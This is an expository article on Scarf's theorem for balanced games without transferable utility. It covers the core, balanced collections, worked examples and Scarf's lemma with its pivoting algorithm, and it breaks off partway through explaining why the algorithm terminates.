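# Scarf's theorem: when balanced games without transferable utility have a nonempty core

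## Games without transferable utility and the core

Scarf's theorem is a result in cooperative game theory, which focuses on what groups of players can achieve together rather than on their individual moves. The American economist Herbert Scarf published it in 1967. The core of a game is the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on by acting on its own. In some games the core is empty, so whatever the players agree on, some group can do better by leaving. Scarf's theorem states that a game in which players cannot freely transfer utility to one another has a nonempty core if the game is balanced.

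### What a coalition can secure

A game has a finite set $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ of players. A coalition is any nonempty set of players, including a single player or all of $N$, which is called the grand coalition. A payoff vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists each player's utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the player prefers. A game with non-transferable utility, or NTU game, consists of the players and, for each coalition $S$, the set $V(S)$ of payoff vectors that $S$ can secure for its members by itself.

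A coalition of players 1 and 2 does not control what player 3 gets, so the definition of $V(\{1,2\})$ needs a convention for the third coordinate. Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, omit it and use shorter vectors with one coordinate per member. Shapley and Vohra (1991), in *On Kakutani's fixed point theorem, the K-K-M-S theorem and the core*, let it be any number. This report uses the second convention, so $V(S)$ contains full-length vectors and restricts only the coordinates of the members of $S$. For example, if $(1, 1, 0)$ belongs to $V(\{1,2\})$, then so do $(1, 1, 500)$ and $(1, 1, -500)$. Geometrically, $V(S)$ is a cylinder. This convention puts the sets of all coalitions in one space, where a single payoff vector can lie in several of them at once, and balancedness is a condition on such vectors.

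What a coalition can achieve "by itself" is ambiguous when outsiders' actions can affect its members' payoffs. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, distinguished two meanings. A coalition is α-effective for a payoff vector if it has a joint strategy that guarantees its members at least those payoffs whatever the outsiders do. It is β-effective if, for every strategy of the outsiders, it has a reply that gives its members at least those payoffs. β-effectiveness is the weaker requirement because the reply may depend on the outsiders' strategy.

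In his example, players 1 and 2 jointly pick one of two rows of a table, and player 3 picks one of two columns. The first row and first column give players 1 and 2 the payoffs $(1, -1)$, the second row and second column give them $(-1, 1)$, and the other two cells give them $(0, 0)$. If players 1 and 2 know player 3's strategy, they can always get $(0, 0)$. If they must commit first, even to a lottery over the rows, player 3 has a column that leaves one of them below zero on average. The pair is therefore β-effective for $(0, 0)$ but not α-effective. Aumann suspected that the β reading would prove more significant, because its core matches the payoffs that can persist when the same players repeat the game indefinitely and any group may deviate together. The theory starts from the sets $V(S)$, and both readings produce sets of the kind it needs. Anyone who applies the theory still has to choose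 a reading, and the choice can change which outcomes a coalition can upset.

### The standing assumptions

Each $V(S)$ is closed, meaning that if $S$ can secure payoffs arbitrarily close to $x$, then it can secure $x$. Without this assumption, the core can be empty for a trivial reason. For example, a single player who can get any payoff below 1, but not 1 itself, can improve on every payoff available to her.

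Each $V(S)$ is also comprehensive, meaning that if it contains $x$, it contains every vector that is no higher than $x$ in any component. The usual justification is that members can always throw utility away. Adding these worse vectors does no harm, because a coalition that wants to leave an agreement has no use for them. The assumption ensures that $V(S)$ has no holes or isolated points, and that from any point strictly inside it all the members can gain at the same time.

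The boundedness assumption uses $a_i$, the most that player $i$ can get alone. Among the vectors in $V(S)$ that give every member $i$ at least $a_i$, the members' payoffs must stay below some fixed ceiling. Without a ceiling, a pair might be able to secure $(t, t)$ for every number $t$, and would then reject any agreement. The ceiling cannot apply to all of $V(S)$ because, where members can pay one another, one of them can have an arbitrarily large payoff if another takes an arbitrarily large loss. No player would accept less than she gets alone, so the bound need not cover those vectors. Finally, $V(S)$ must be neither empty nor the whole space.

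Scarf's theorem holds without two assumptions that Aumann had made. One is that each $V(S)$ is convex, so that it contains every average of two of its vectors. The other is superadditivity, which means that two coalitions with no common member can achieve together whatever they can achieve separately. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, gave a new proof that uses neither assumption and relies only on which payoffs are higher and which are close together. Applying a continuous increasing function to a player's utility therefore does not change which agreements are in the core. Utilities have to rank outcomes for each player, but they need not measure how much one player's gain is worth against another's loss.

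### Blocking and the core

A coalition $S$ blocks a payoff vector $x$ if it can by itself give every one of its members strictly more than $x$ does. In symbols, there is a $y$ in $V(S)$ with $y_i > x_i$ for all $i$ in $S$. Because $V(S)$ is comprehensive, this happens exactly when $x$ lies in the interior of $V(S)$. The core consists of the payoff vectors that are feasible for the grand coalition and that no coalition blocks:

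$$\text{core} = V(N) \setminus \bigcup_{S} \operatorname{int} V(S).$$

The union includes $S = N$, so the core excludes any agreement that all the players could improve on together. The union also includes the single-player coalitions, so no player gets less in the core than she could get alone.

A coalition blocks only if it can give every member strictly more. If it could also block when at least one member gained and none lost, blocking would be easier and the core could only shrink. When members can pay one another without loss, the two rules give the same core, because a member who gains can pass a small part of the gain to each of the others. Without such payments, the core can be nonempty under the strict rule and empty under the looser one. For example, suppose player 1 has a piece of work that needs one partner, either player 2 or player 3. Each of the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$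 can secure 1 for both its members, and a player who is left out gets 0. If 1 works with 2, the payoffs are $(1, 1, 0)$. Player 3 would gain by replacing player 2, but player 1 would not gain from the switch, so no coalition blocks under the strict rule. Under the looser rule, $\{1,3\}$ blocks $(1, 1, 0)$ and $\{1,2\}$ blocks $(1, 0, 1)$, and the core is empty.

That game satisfies Scarf's condition, so his theorem would be false under the looser rule. The strict rule has a drawback too, because it keeps the vector $(1, 0, 0)$ in the core even though player 2's share is wasted. Player 1 already has the most she can get, so she has no reason to help improve it.

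### Games with transferable utility

In a game with transferable utility, or TU game, each coalition has one number $v(S)$, which its members may divide as they like. This is a special case of an NTU game. The set of payoff vectors that $S$ can secure is

$$V(S) = \Big\{ x : \sum_{i \in S} x_i \le v(S) \Big\},$$

which is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat surface along which each unit that one member gives up is a unit that another receives. A coalition fails to block $x$ exactly when its members already get at least $v(S)$ between them. So the core of a TU game is the set of ways to divide $v(N)$ that satisfy $\sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, and asking whether it is empty means asking whether a finite list of linear inequalities has a solution.

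The smallest example in which it has none needs three players. Any two of them can take a prize of 1 and split it. One player alone gets nothing, and all three together still have only the one prize. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, describe it as the division of one dollar by majority vote. Start from equal thirds. Players 1 and 2 can leave with a half each. Player 3, now with nothing, can offer player 1 two thirds and keep one third. Player 2 can then offer player 3 a half, and the three are back at an even split between two of them with different names attached. No division ends the process, and adding up the demands shows why:

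$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 1, \qquad x_2 + x_3 \ge 1, \qquad x_1 + x_3 \ge 1.$$

Each player appears in two of the inequalities, so adding them gives $2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) \ge 3$. The total must therefore be at least $3/2$, but only 1 is available, so the core is empty. If the joint prize were exactly $3/2$, the core would be the single point $(1/2, 1/2, 1/2)$. With two players, the core is nonempty as long as they can get at least as much together as the sum of what each can get alone.

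The Bondareva–Shapley theorem turns this arithmetic into a general test. Suppose each coalition has a nonnegative weight and, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. A TU game has a nonempty core if and only if, for every such weighting, the weighted sum of the coalitions' values is at most $v(N)$. In the prize game, a weight of $1/2$ on each pair gives $3/2$, which exceeds $v(N)$, so the core is empty. Olga Bondareva obtained the theorem from the duality theorem of linear programming. Finding the smallest total payoff that would satisfy every coalition is a minimisation problem, and by duality this total equals the largest weighted sum. The core is nonempty exactly when $v(N)$ is at least this total.

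The proof for TU games no longer works when the sets $V(S)$ have curved or broken boundaries, so Scarf had to find a different one. Bludov and Musin point out that balancedness is both necessary and sufficient for a nonempty core in TU games but only sufficient in NTU games.

### Why utility may not be transferable

Kaneko and Wooders separate transferable utility into two assumptions, either of which can fail. First, the rules of the game must allow side payments, which are transfers of money on top of whatever else the players agree. Second, player $i$'s utility must have the form $u_i(z) + m$, where $z$ is the outcome and $m$ is the money received or paid. An extra unit of money then adds the same amount to utility whether the player is rich or poor, which is a fair approximation only when payments are small relative to incomes.

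Often no money is involved, or the rules forbid paying for consent, as they do in most voting. Some goods cannot be split. If two people want the same house and have nothing else to trade, only one gets it, and no payoff vector lies halfway between the two outcomes. Transfers can also lose value. Bludov and Musin imagine two players who work together, but only the first can receive the payment, and they must pay a bank fee to share it. Suppose the payment is 100 and the fee is a fifth of the amount the first player sends. The pair can then secure $(100, 0)$, $(50, 40)$ or $(0, 80)$. No single number $v(\{1,2\})$ describes these possibilities, because the total depends on how the players divide the money.

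In a voting example from Kaneko and Wooders, the core is empty when utility is transferable and nonempty when it is not. Three voters choose between two options by majority. The first option gives them utilities $(10, 10, 0)$ and the second gives $(0, 0, 15)$. If they may pay one another, players 1 and 2 can secure 20 between them, and each pair that includes player 3 can secure 15. A core allocation would have to give the three players at least half the sum of the pairs' values, which is 25, but together they can get only 20, so the core is empty. Without payments, the first option is stable, because players 1 and 2 already get their highest possible utility and player 3 cannot offer either of them more. Allowing transfers removes this stable outcome, so the difference between the NTU game and the TU game is more than a technical complication.

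### Early history

The idea of the core is older than game theory. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth described the trades that no group of traders would want to undo by dealing among themselves, and called them the contract curve. In the 1950s Martin Shubik recognised that this was the core of a market. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used the notion in the 1944 book that founded game theory, but Aumann credits Donald Gillies with the first explicit definition, for TU games, and historians usually credit Lloyd Shapley as well. Shapley and Shubik published an abstract on games with ordinal utilities in 1953. Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, cited it when they studied such games, and a year later Aumann defined their core by replacing the number $v(S)$ with a set of payoff vectors. Bondareva published her theorem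 in Russian in 1962 and 1963, and Shapley, who had found it independently, published his version in 1967. By then Scarf had extended the idea to games without transferable utility. A revised version of his discussion paper, Scarf (1965), *The core of an N person game*, is dated 7 September 1965, and *Econometrica* published the article under the same title in 1967.

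## The balancedness condition

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem assigns weights to coalitions in a TU game and compares the weighted sum of their values with $v(N)$. In an NTU game a coalition has no single value, so this sum is undefined. Scarf kept the weights but compared sets of payoff vectors instead of sums. His condition requires that if every coalition with positive weight can secure a payoff vector for its own members, the grand coalition can achieve that vector too.

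### Balanced collections

A collection $\mathcal{B}$ of coalitions is balanced if it has weights like those in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, that is, nonnegative numbers $\lambda_S$ with

$$\sum_{S \in \mathcal{B}\,:\, i \in S} \lambda_S = 1 \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

The weights are easiest to understand as shares of time, an interpretation that Bludov and Musin take from the mathematical economist Vladimir Danilov. Each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions. A coalition $S$ operates only while all its members are present, so each member spends the same amount of time in it, $\lambda_S$. A collection is balanced if the players can spend all their time in its coalitions.

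If every weight is 1, each player spends all her time in a single coalition, and the coalitions form a partition of the players. Shapley therefore described balanced collections as generalized partitions. The simplest balanced collection that is neither a partition nor a mixture of partitions consists of the three pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ in a three-player game. Each pair has weight $1/2$, so every player spends half her time with each of the other two.

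These shares are a budget of hours and need not fit into a timetable. Any two of the three pairs have a member in common, so only one pair can meet at a time. If each player has eight working hours, each pair meets for four. The three meetings then take twelve hours, with each player idle for four, so they cannot fit into an eight-hour day. At any moment, a group that splits up can only form a partition, so a group that can do whatever its partitions can do may still be unable to match a balanced collection.

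The weights can differ between coalitions. Shapley's example with four players consists of $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$, $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$, with weights $1/3$, $1/3$, $1/3$ and $2/3$. Player 1 belongs to the three pairs, so her total is $1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1$. Each of the others belongs to one pair and the trio, so their totals are $1/3 + 2/3 = 1$. No other weights work, because players 2, 3 and 4 all belong to the trio, so their pairs with player 1 must have equal weights, and player 1's total then fixes each of these at $1/3$.

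We can check the same example with whole numbers. If we list each pair once and the trio twice, every player appears three times. Any list in which all the players appear equally often gives a balanced collection. The weight of a coalition is the number of times it appears divided by the number of times each player appears, and Shapley called this second number the depth. *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics* (Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter, 2025) also describes a family that includes the three pairs. Each collection in the family comes from a partition into $s \ge 2$ blocks, with each block replaced by the coalition of everyone outside it. Each player belongs to all but one of the new coalitions, so a weight of $1/(s-1)$ on each balances them.

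### Shapley's geometric test

Balanced collections also have a geometric description. Put the players at the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three players and a tetrahedron for four. Each coalition $S$ corresponds to the face whose corners are its members. Let $m^S$ be the centre of gravity of that face, so that $m^N$ is the centre of the whole simplex. By Shapley's test, a collection is balanced if and only if $m^N$ is a weighted average of the points $m^S$ for the coalitions $S$ in the collection, which means that it lies in their convex hull.

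The two sets of weights differ only by a factor. If the $\lambda_S$ balance the collection, then

$$m^N = \sum_{S \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{\lambda_S |S|}{n}\, m^S,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of members of $S$. The coefficients sum to 1 because $\sum_S \lambda_S |S|$ is the total time of all the players, which is $n$. Starting from an average with coefficients $c_S$, the balancing weights are $\lambda_S = n c_S / |S|$.

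In the triangle, single players are corners and pairs are midpoints of sides. The three midpoints form a smaller triangle around the same centre, so the three pairs are balanced. The line from corner 1 to the midpoint of the opposite side passes through the centre, so $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ are balanced. The segment between the midpoints for $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ misses the centre, so those two pairs are not balanced. Players 2 and 3 would each have to work full time with player 1, who would need twice the time she has. In Shapley's four-player example, the centre of the tetrahedron lies halfway between the centre of the face opposite corner 1 and the average of the midpoints of the three edges that meet at that corner, so the coefficients are $1/2$ for the trio and $1/6$ for each pair.

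Laplace Mermoud and colleagues recall another test, due to the game theorists Jean Derks and Hans Peters, for whether a collection can be balanced with all weights positive. Suppose utility is moved among the players without changing its total. If the collection is balanced, then either every coalition in it keeps the same total, or some coalition gains while another loses. The pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ fail this test, since taking 1 from each of players 2 and 3 and giving 2 to player 1 increases both pairs' totals.

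### Scarf's condition and theorem

A game is balanced if, for every balanced collection $\mathcal{B}$,

$$\bigcap_{S \in \mathcal{B}} V(S) \subseteq V(N).$$

A game is balanced if every payoff vector that is feasible for all the coalitions in some balanced collection is also feasible for the grand coalition. Each $V(S)$ restricts only the payoffs of the members of $S$, so a vector in the intersection of these sets must satisfy, for each player, the limits set by every coalition in the collection that she belongs to.

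By Scarf's theorem, every balanced game that satisfies the standing assumptions on the sets $V(S)$ has a nonempty core. Scarf proved it with a finite algorithm and Shapley with a theorem about coverings of a simplex. Both proofs find a payoff vector that no coalition blocks and that every coalition in some balanced collection can secure. Balancedness implies that this vector is in $V(N)$, and so in the core.

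In the time interpretation, the players divide their time among the coalitions of a balanced collection. If $x$ lies in the intersection, each coalition can give every member $i$ a payoff at the rate $x_i$ while it is active. Every player can therefore receive her payoff in $x$ all the time by working part-time in smaller groups. Balancedness requires that the whole group can match any payoffs supported in this way.

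The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the group may fail to match some such $x$ and still have a stable agreement. If $x$ is not in $V(N)$, every agreement the group can reach gives at least one player less than her part of $x$. But a coalition blocks only if all its members gain, so one dissatisfied player is not enough.

Authors differ on whether the weights may be zero. Goldberg (2009), in *Balanced set systems*, gives the example of $\{1\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{3\}$. The weights 1, 1 and 0 balance this collection, but no positive weights do, because $\{2,3\}$ is the only coalition containing player 2, so its weight must be 1, which leaves 0 for $\{3\}$. As Goldberg notes, both conventions give the same balanced games. Including a coalition with weight zero can only shrink the intersection, so if the intersection without it lies in $V(N)$, the intersection with it does too.

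Balancedness, like the core, is preserved under any continuous, strictly increasing rescaling of each player's utility, because the same rescaling applies to a player's payoffs in every coalition. The condition doesn't involve adding utilities across players or averaging a player's payoffs across coalitions.

### Minimal collections

A balanced collection stays balanced when coalitions are added, because the new members can have weight zero. Scarf's condition needs to be checked only for minimal balanced collections, which are those that contain no smaller balanced collection. Every balanced collection contains a minimal one, and removing coalitions can only enlarge the intersection of the sets $V(S)$. If the enlarged intersection lies in $V(N)$, so does the original one.

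A proof in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) shows how to reduce a balanced collection. Each coalition is represented by a column with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everyone else. If the columns are linearly dependent, the weights can move in some direction without changing any player's total. They move in that direction until one weight reaches zero, and that coalition is dropped. For example, suppose there are three players, with weight $1/4$ on each pair and $1/2$ on each player alone. Raising each pair's weight by $t$ and lowering each single player's weight by $2t$ keeps every total at 1. At $t = 1/4$, the single-player coalitions drop out and the three pairs remain with weight $1/2$ each.

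The procedure stops when the columns are linearly independent. The weights are then unique, and they are rational because they solve linear equations whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. A minimal collection has at most $n$ members, since at most $n$ columns of length $n$ can be linearly independent.

For three players there are six minimal collections:

- the grand coalition $\{1,2,3\}$ by itself, with weight 1;
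- the three single players, with weight 1 each;
- a pair and the remaining player, with weight 1 each, which can happen in three ways;
- the three pairs, with weight $1/2$ each.

The list is complete. A minimal collection containing the grand coalition has no other members, because the grand coalition is balanced by itself. Any other minimal collection consists of pairs and single players. If it has no pairs, it must be the three single players. If it has all three pairs, it can contain nothing else. If it has one pair, it must also contain the remaining player alone, and these two coalitions form a partition. Suppose it has exactly two pairs, say $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. Player 1 cannot give all her time to both, so player 2 or player 3 has time left and must spend it alone. If player 2 does, then $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ form a partition, so the collection was not minimal.

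In 1965 Bezalel Peleg published a method for building the minimal balanced collections for $n+1$ players from those for $n$. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter turned it into a computer program in *Core stability and other applications of minimal balanced collections* (2022). In one of their examples, players 1 and 2 start by spending half their time together and half alone. Player 3 then joins each of them during the time alone, which produces the three pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$.

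The program found 6 minimal collections for three players, 42 for four and 1,292 for five. The corresponding numbers of partitions are 5, 15 and 52, so partitions become a small minority as players are added. Bludov and Zuev proved that the number of minimal collections is approximately $2^{n^2-n+1}/n!$ for large $n$. Checking every collection is therefore impractical except in small groups, unless the game's structure allows many collections to be checked at once. In an NTU game, each check also requires comparing whole sets of payoff vectors.

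### The case of transferable utility

In a TU game, each check reduces to one inequality, and Scarf's condition becomes the Bondareva–Shapley condition

$$\sum_{S \in \mathcal{B}} \lambda_S v(S) \le v(N).$$

Suppose first that the inequality holds for a balanced collection and that $x$ is feasible for every coalition in it, so that $\sum_{i \in S} x_i \le v(S)$. Multiply each of these inequalities by $\lambda_S$ and add them. Each player's payoff appears with total weight 1, so

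$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i \;\le\; \sum_{S \in \mathcal{B}} \lambda_S v(S) \;\le\; v(N),$$

and $x$ is feasible for the grand coalition.

For the other direction, take a minimal balanced collection. The indicator vectors of its coalitions are linearly independent, so some $x$ satisfies $\sum_{i \in S} x_i = v(S)$ for every $S$ in the collection, and this $x$ lies in each $V(S)$. If Scarf's condition holds, $x$ also lies in $V(N)$, so its total is at most $v(N)$. That total equals the weighted sum of the coalitions' values, so the inequality holds for minimal collections. Any other balancing weights are a weighted average of the weights of minimal collections, so it holds for them too.

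*Cooperative Game Theory* (Grabisch 2021) gives an example in which three cities save money by sharing connections to a power plant. Cities 1 and 2 can save 90 together, cities 1 and 3 can save 100, cities 2 and 3 can save 120, and all three can save 220. A city alone saves nothing. The vector $(35, 55, 65)$ gives each pair exactly its value. Its total, 155, is half the sum of the pairs' values, as the weights of $1/2$ require. Partitions into smaller coalitions require at most 120. The game is balanced because 220 exceeds both totals. If the joint saving fell to 155, the core would shrink to the single point $(35, 55, 65)$, and below 155 it would be empty.

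*Core stability and other applications of minimal balanced collections* also states that no inequality from a minimal collection follows from the others, apart from the trivial one for the grand coalition. The list of minimal collections therefore cannot be shortened for TU games. Because the list is finite, *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) describes the TU games with a nonempty core as a polyhedron, a region bounded by finitely many flat faces.

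### The three-player cycle

A small game without transfers can satisfy the condition for every partition and still fail it. Suppose three players can form pairs. Each of the pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{3,1\}$ has one way of working together, which gives 2 to the player named first and 1 to the other. Player 1 therefore does best with player 2, player 2 with player 3, and player 3 with player 1. A player alone gets 0. As always, a coalition can also secure anything lower.

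Suppose the grand coalition can only let one pair work together and leave the third player alone. With payoffs listed in the order 1, 2, 3, its options are $(2,1,0)$, $(0,2,1)$ and $(1,0,2)$. The pair $\{2,3\}$ blocks the first, because player 2 rises from 1 to 2 and player 3 from 0 to 1. Similarly, $\{3,1\}$ blocks the second and $\{1,2\}$ blocks the third. The same pairs also block any lower payoffs, so the core is empty.

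The three pairs show that this game violates Scarf's condition. Player 1 can get up to 2 with player 2 but only 1 with player 3, so a payoff vector that is feasible for both pairs gives her at most 1. The same holds for players 2 and 3. The intersection of the three sets $V(S)$ therefore consists of $(1,1,1)$ and everything below it. Since the pairs are balanced, Scarf's condition requires $(1,1,1)$ to be in $V(N)$, but each of the grand coalition's options leaves someone with 0.

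The grand coalition now gets one more option, a joint project that gives each player $g$. If $g$ is below 1, any pair can block $(g,g,g)$, since its members can get 2 and 1. The three older options are still blocked, so the core remains empty. At $g = 1$ the game is balanced. The collection containing only the grand coalition satisfies the condition trivially, and the table covers the other five minimal collections. The vectors common to all the coalitions in a collection are those no higher than the vector in the second column.

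| Minimal collection | Highest common payoffs | Option of the grand coalition that reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| $\{1\}, \{2\}, \{3\}$ | $(0,0,0)$ | any of the options |
| $\{1,2\}, \{3\}$ | $(2,1,0)$ | $(2,1,0)$ |
| $\{2,3\}, \{1\}$ | $(0,2,1)$ | $(0,2,1)$ |
| $\{3,1\}, \{2\}$ | $(1,0,2)$ | $(1,0,2)$ |
| $\{1,2\}, \{2,3\}, \{3,1\}$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $(g,g,g)$, if $g \ge 1$ |

Scarf's theorem now guarantees a nonempty core, and $(1,1,1)$ is in it. In each pair, the player named first would get 2 instead of 1 by leaving, but the partner would still get 1 and so has no reason to leave. At $g = 1$ this is the only point in the core, because any pair whose second-named player gets less than 1 can block. For higher values of $g$, the game stays balanced and $(g,g,g)$ is in the core. In this game, the core is therefore nonempty for exactly the values of $g$ at which the game is balanced.

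The first four rows of the table hold whatever $g$ is, so checking only partitions would not reveal the problem. The problem also depends on the cycle. In the earlier game where player 1 needs either player 2 or player 3 as a partner, the pair $\{2,3\}$ can secure nothing. The highest vector common to the three pairs is $(1,0,0)$, which the grand coalition can reach, and the game is balanced without any joint project.

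Transfers would raise the threshold in the cycle. If the players could pay one another, each pair would have 3 to divide, and the three pairs with weight $1/2$ would require a total of 4.5 from the grand coalition, so the joint project would have to pay each player 1.5. At $g = 1.2$, $(1.2, 1.2, 1.2)$ is stable without transfers, because player 1 cannot offer player 2 more than 1. With transfers, players 1 and 2 could leave and take 1.5 each. If every payoff of 2 were replaced by 200, the project would have to pay each player 100.5 with transfers, but $g = 1$ would still be enough without them, because the replacement does not change any player's ranking of the outcomes.

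## Scarf's lemma and its pivoting algorithm

To prove his theorem, Scarf needed a payoff vector that no coalition blocks and a balanced collection of coalitions that can each secure that vector. Either is easy to find without the other. If every player's payoff is high enough, no coalition can block, but no coalition can provide those payoffs. The single-player coalitions form a balanced collection, but larger coalitions can usually improve on what players get alone. Scarf's lemma shows that one set of coalitions can meet both requirements. The lemma is stated in terms of two matrices, without reference to games, and Scarf proved it with an algorithm that finds a solution in finitely many steps.

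### The statement

The lemma starts from a matrix $B$ with $n$ rows and $m > n$ columns, a list $b$ of $n$ nonnegative numbers, and a second matrix $C$ the same size as $B$. In the application to games, each row stands for a player and each column for one way a coalition can work together. Each column of $B$ has a 1 for each coalition member and a 0 for everyone else, and the same column of $C$ lists the members' payoffs.

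Kintali (2008), in *Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems*, gives the following conditions. The first $n$ columns of $B$ form the identity matrix, so column $i$ has a 1 in row $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The nonnegative solutions of $Bx = b$ form a bounded set. In row $i$ of $C$, the entry in column $i$ is the lowest, and the entries in the rest of the first $n$ columns are the highest:

$$c_{ii} \le c_{ik} \le c_{ij} \quad \text{for } i, j \le n,\; j \ne i,\; k > n.$$

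Under these conditions there is a set $J$ of $n$ columns with two properties:

- The equations $Bx = b$ have a nonnegative solution in which only columns in $J$ have positive weight.
- For every column $k$ there is a row $i$ in which $c_{ik} \le c_{ij}$ for all $j$ in $J$.

With a single row, $J$ is a single column, and the second property makes it the one with the largest entry in $C$. The lemma then reduces to the fact that one player can pick her best option. With several rows, the players rank the columns differently, and the lemma becomes hard to prove because the columns in $J$ must also satisfy the equations.

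The boundedness condition holds automatically when the columns of $B$ are membership vectors, since a coalition's weight cannot exceed $b_i$ for any member $i$. In the three-player cycle, with the columns in the order $\{1\}, \{2\}, \{3\}, \{1,2\}, \{2,3\}, \{3,1\}$, the matrices are

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&1&0&1\\ 0&1&0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&1&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 0&20&21&2&10&1\\ 20&0&21&1&2&10\\ 20&21&0&10&1&2 \end{pmatrix},$$

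and $b = (1, 1, 1+\delta)$ for a small positive $\delta$. With $\delta = 0$, the equations $Bx = b$ would be exactly the requirement that each player's weights sum to 1. The reason for the $\delta$ is that it prevents ties.

The entries 0, 1 and 2 in $C$ are the members' payoffs. The larger entries are for players outside the coalition, and they are large so that only a member can give a reason for rejecting the coalition's offer. Their exact values do not matter, because the lemma uses only the order of the entries within each row. *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages* (Faenza, He and Sethuraman, 2023) illustrates its definitions with a matrix that ranks the three pairs in the same way but contains only the numbers 0 to 5.

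### Feasible and ordinal bases

The two properties of $J$ correspond to two kinds of basis. A feasible basis is a set $F$ of $n$ linearly independent columns of $B$ such that some nonnegative weights $x$ on only those columns solve $Bx = b$. The weights are unique because the columns are independent.

An ordinal basis is a set $O$ of $n$ columns of $C$ whose row minima no column exceeds in every row. If

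$$u_i = \min_{j \in O} c_{ij}$$

is the lowest entry of row $i$ among the columns in $O$, then every column $k$ of $C$ must have $c_{ik} \le u_i$ for at least one $i$. In a game, $u_i$ is a payoff that player $i$ gets at least in every coalition of $O$ she belongs to. A column that exceeded every minimum would be an offer that all the members of some coalition preferred.

By the lemma, some set of columns is both a feasible and an ordinal basis. In the cycle, the columns of the three single players form a feasible basis with weights $1$, $1$ and $1+\delta$. They are not an ordinal basis, because their row minima are $(0,0,0)$ and the column $(2,1,10)$ of $\{1,2\}$ exceeds these in every row. The columns of $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ have row minima $(10,0,0)$. Only $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$ have an entry above 10 in the first row, and each has a 0 in its own row, so no column exceeds all three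 minima. These columns therefore form an ordinal basis, but not a feasible one, because none of the three coalitions contains player 1.

If no row of $C$ contains the same number twice, each column of an ordinal basis contains exactly one of the row minima. A column that contained none would exceed the minima in every row, contradicting the definition. So each of the $n$ columns contains at least one minimum, and since there are only $n$ minima, each contains exactly one. The ordinal pivot depends on this.

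### The two pivots

The algorithm keeps one basis of each kind and changes one column at a time. For the feasible basis it uses the pivot of the simplex method, the standard procedure for solving linear programmes. Suppose column $t$ is to enter the feasible basis $F$. It is a combination of the columns already there, with coefficients $y_j$, so raising its weight from 0 to $\theta$ changes the weight of each column $j$ in $F$ from $x_j$ to $x_j - \theta y_j$. The weight $\theta$ rises until one of the others reaches zero, which happens at

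$$\theta = \min_{j \in F,\; y_j > 0} \frac{x_j}{y_j}.$$

The column whose weight reaches zero leaves. Since the solutions of $Bx = b$ form a bounded set, some weight must reach zero eventually.

In the ordinal pivot, by contrast, the leaving column comes first and determines which column enters. *Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs* (Chandrasekaran, Faenza and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule in detail. Suppose column $\ell$ leaves the ordinal basis $O$, and let $p$ be the row whose minimum it contained. The minimum of row $p$ is now the next lowest entry, in some column $r$. But $r$ already contained the minimum of another row $q$, so it now contains two minima. Each column of an ordinal basis contains exactly one row minimum, so the entering column must have the lowest entry in either row $p$ or row $q$.

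Whichever of these rows it is, the entering column must exceed the remaining minima in all the other rows. Among the columns that do so, it must have the highest entry in the chosen row, since otherwise a better candidate would exceed all the new minima. For row $p$ this column is $\ell$ itself, which would only restore the old basis. The algorithm therefore chooses the column for row $q$:

$$j^* = \arg\max \Big\{ c_{qk} \;:\; k \notin O,\; c_{ik} > \min_{j \in O \setminus \{\ell\}} c_{ij} \text{ for all } i \ne q \Big\}.$$

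After the pivot, the minimum of row $p$ rises, the minimum of row $q$ falls, and the other row minima stay the same. In a game, one player's payoff rises and another's falls.

A column for row $q$ exists as long as at least one of the remaining columns is not among the first $n$. Column $q$ then qualifies, because its entries in the other rows are higher than those of any column outside the first $n$. If all the remaining columns are among the first $n$, each has the lowest possible entry in its own row. No other column can go below it there, so the old basis is the only completion. In every other case, removing a column from an ordinal basis leaves a set with exactly two completions.

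### The path and why it ends

The algorithm starts from the feasible basis $\{1, \dots, n\}$. Its first ordinal basis consists of columns $2, \dots, n$ and, from the columns beyond the first $n$, the one with the highest entry in row 1. The two bases share all but one column. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. The column that is in the ordinal basis but not in the feasible basis enters the feasible basis by a simplex pivot.
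2. The column that has just left the feasible basis also leaves the ordinal basis, and an ordinal pivot replaces it.

Until the algorithm stops, column 1 is in the feasible basis but not in the ordinal basis, and the ordinal basis contains every other column of the feasible basis. The algorithm stops when column 1 leaves the feasible basis or enters the ordinal basis, because the two bases are then the same.

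It is not obvious that this ever happens, because the minima move up and down and no quantity improves at every step, as the objective does in the simplex method. Kintali sets out the argument as a graph whose points are the feasible bases that contain column 1 and the ordinal bases that do not. A line connects a feasible basis with an ordinal basis if column 1 is the only column of the feasible basis that is not in the ordinal basis. Each step of the algorithm follows one of these lines.

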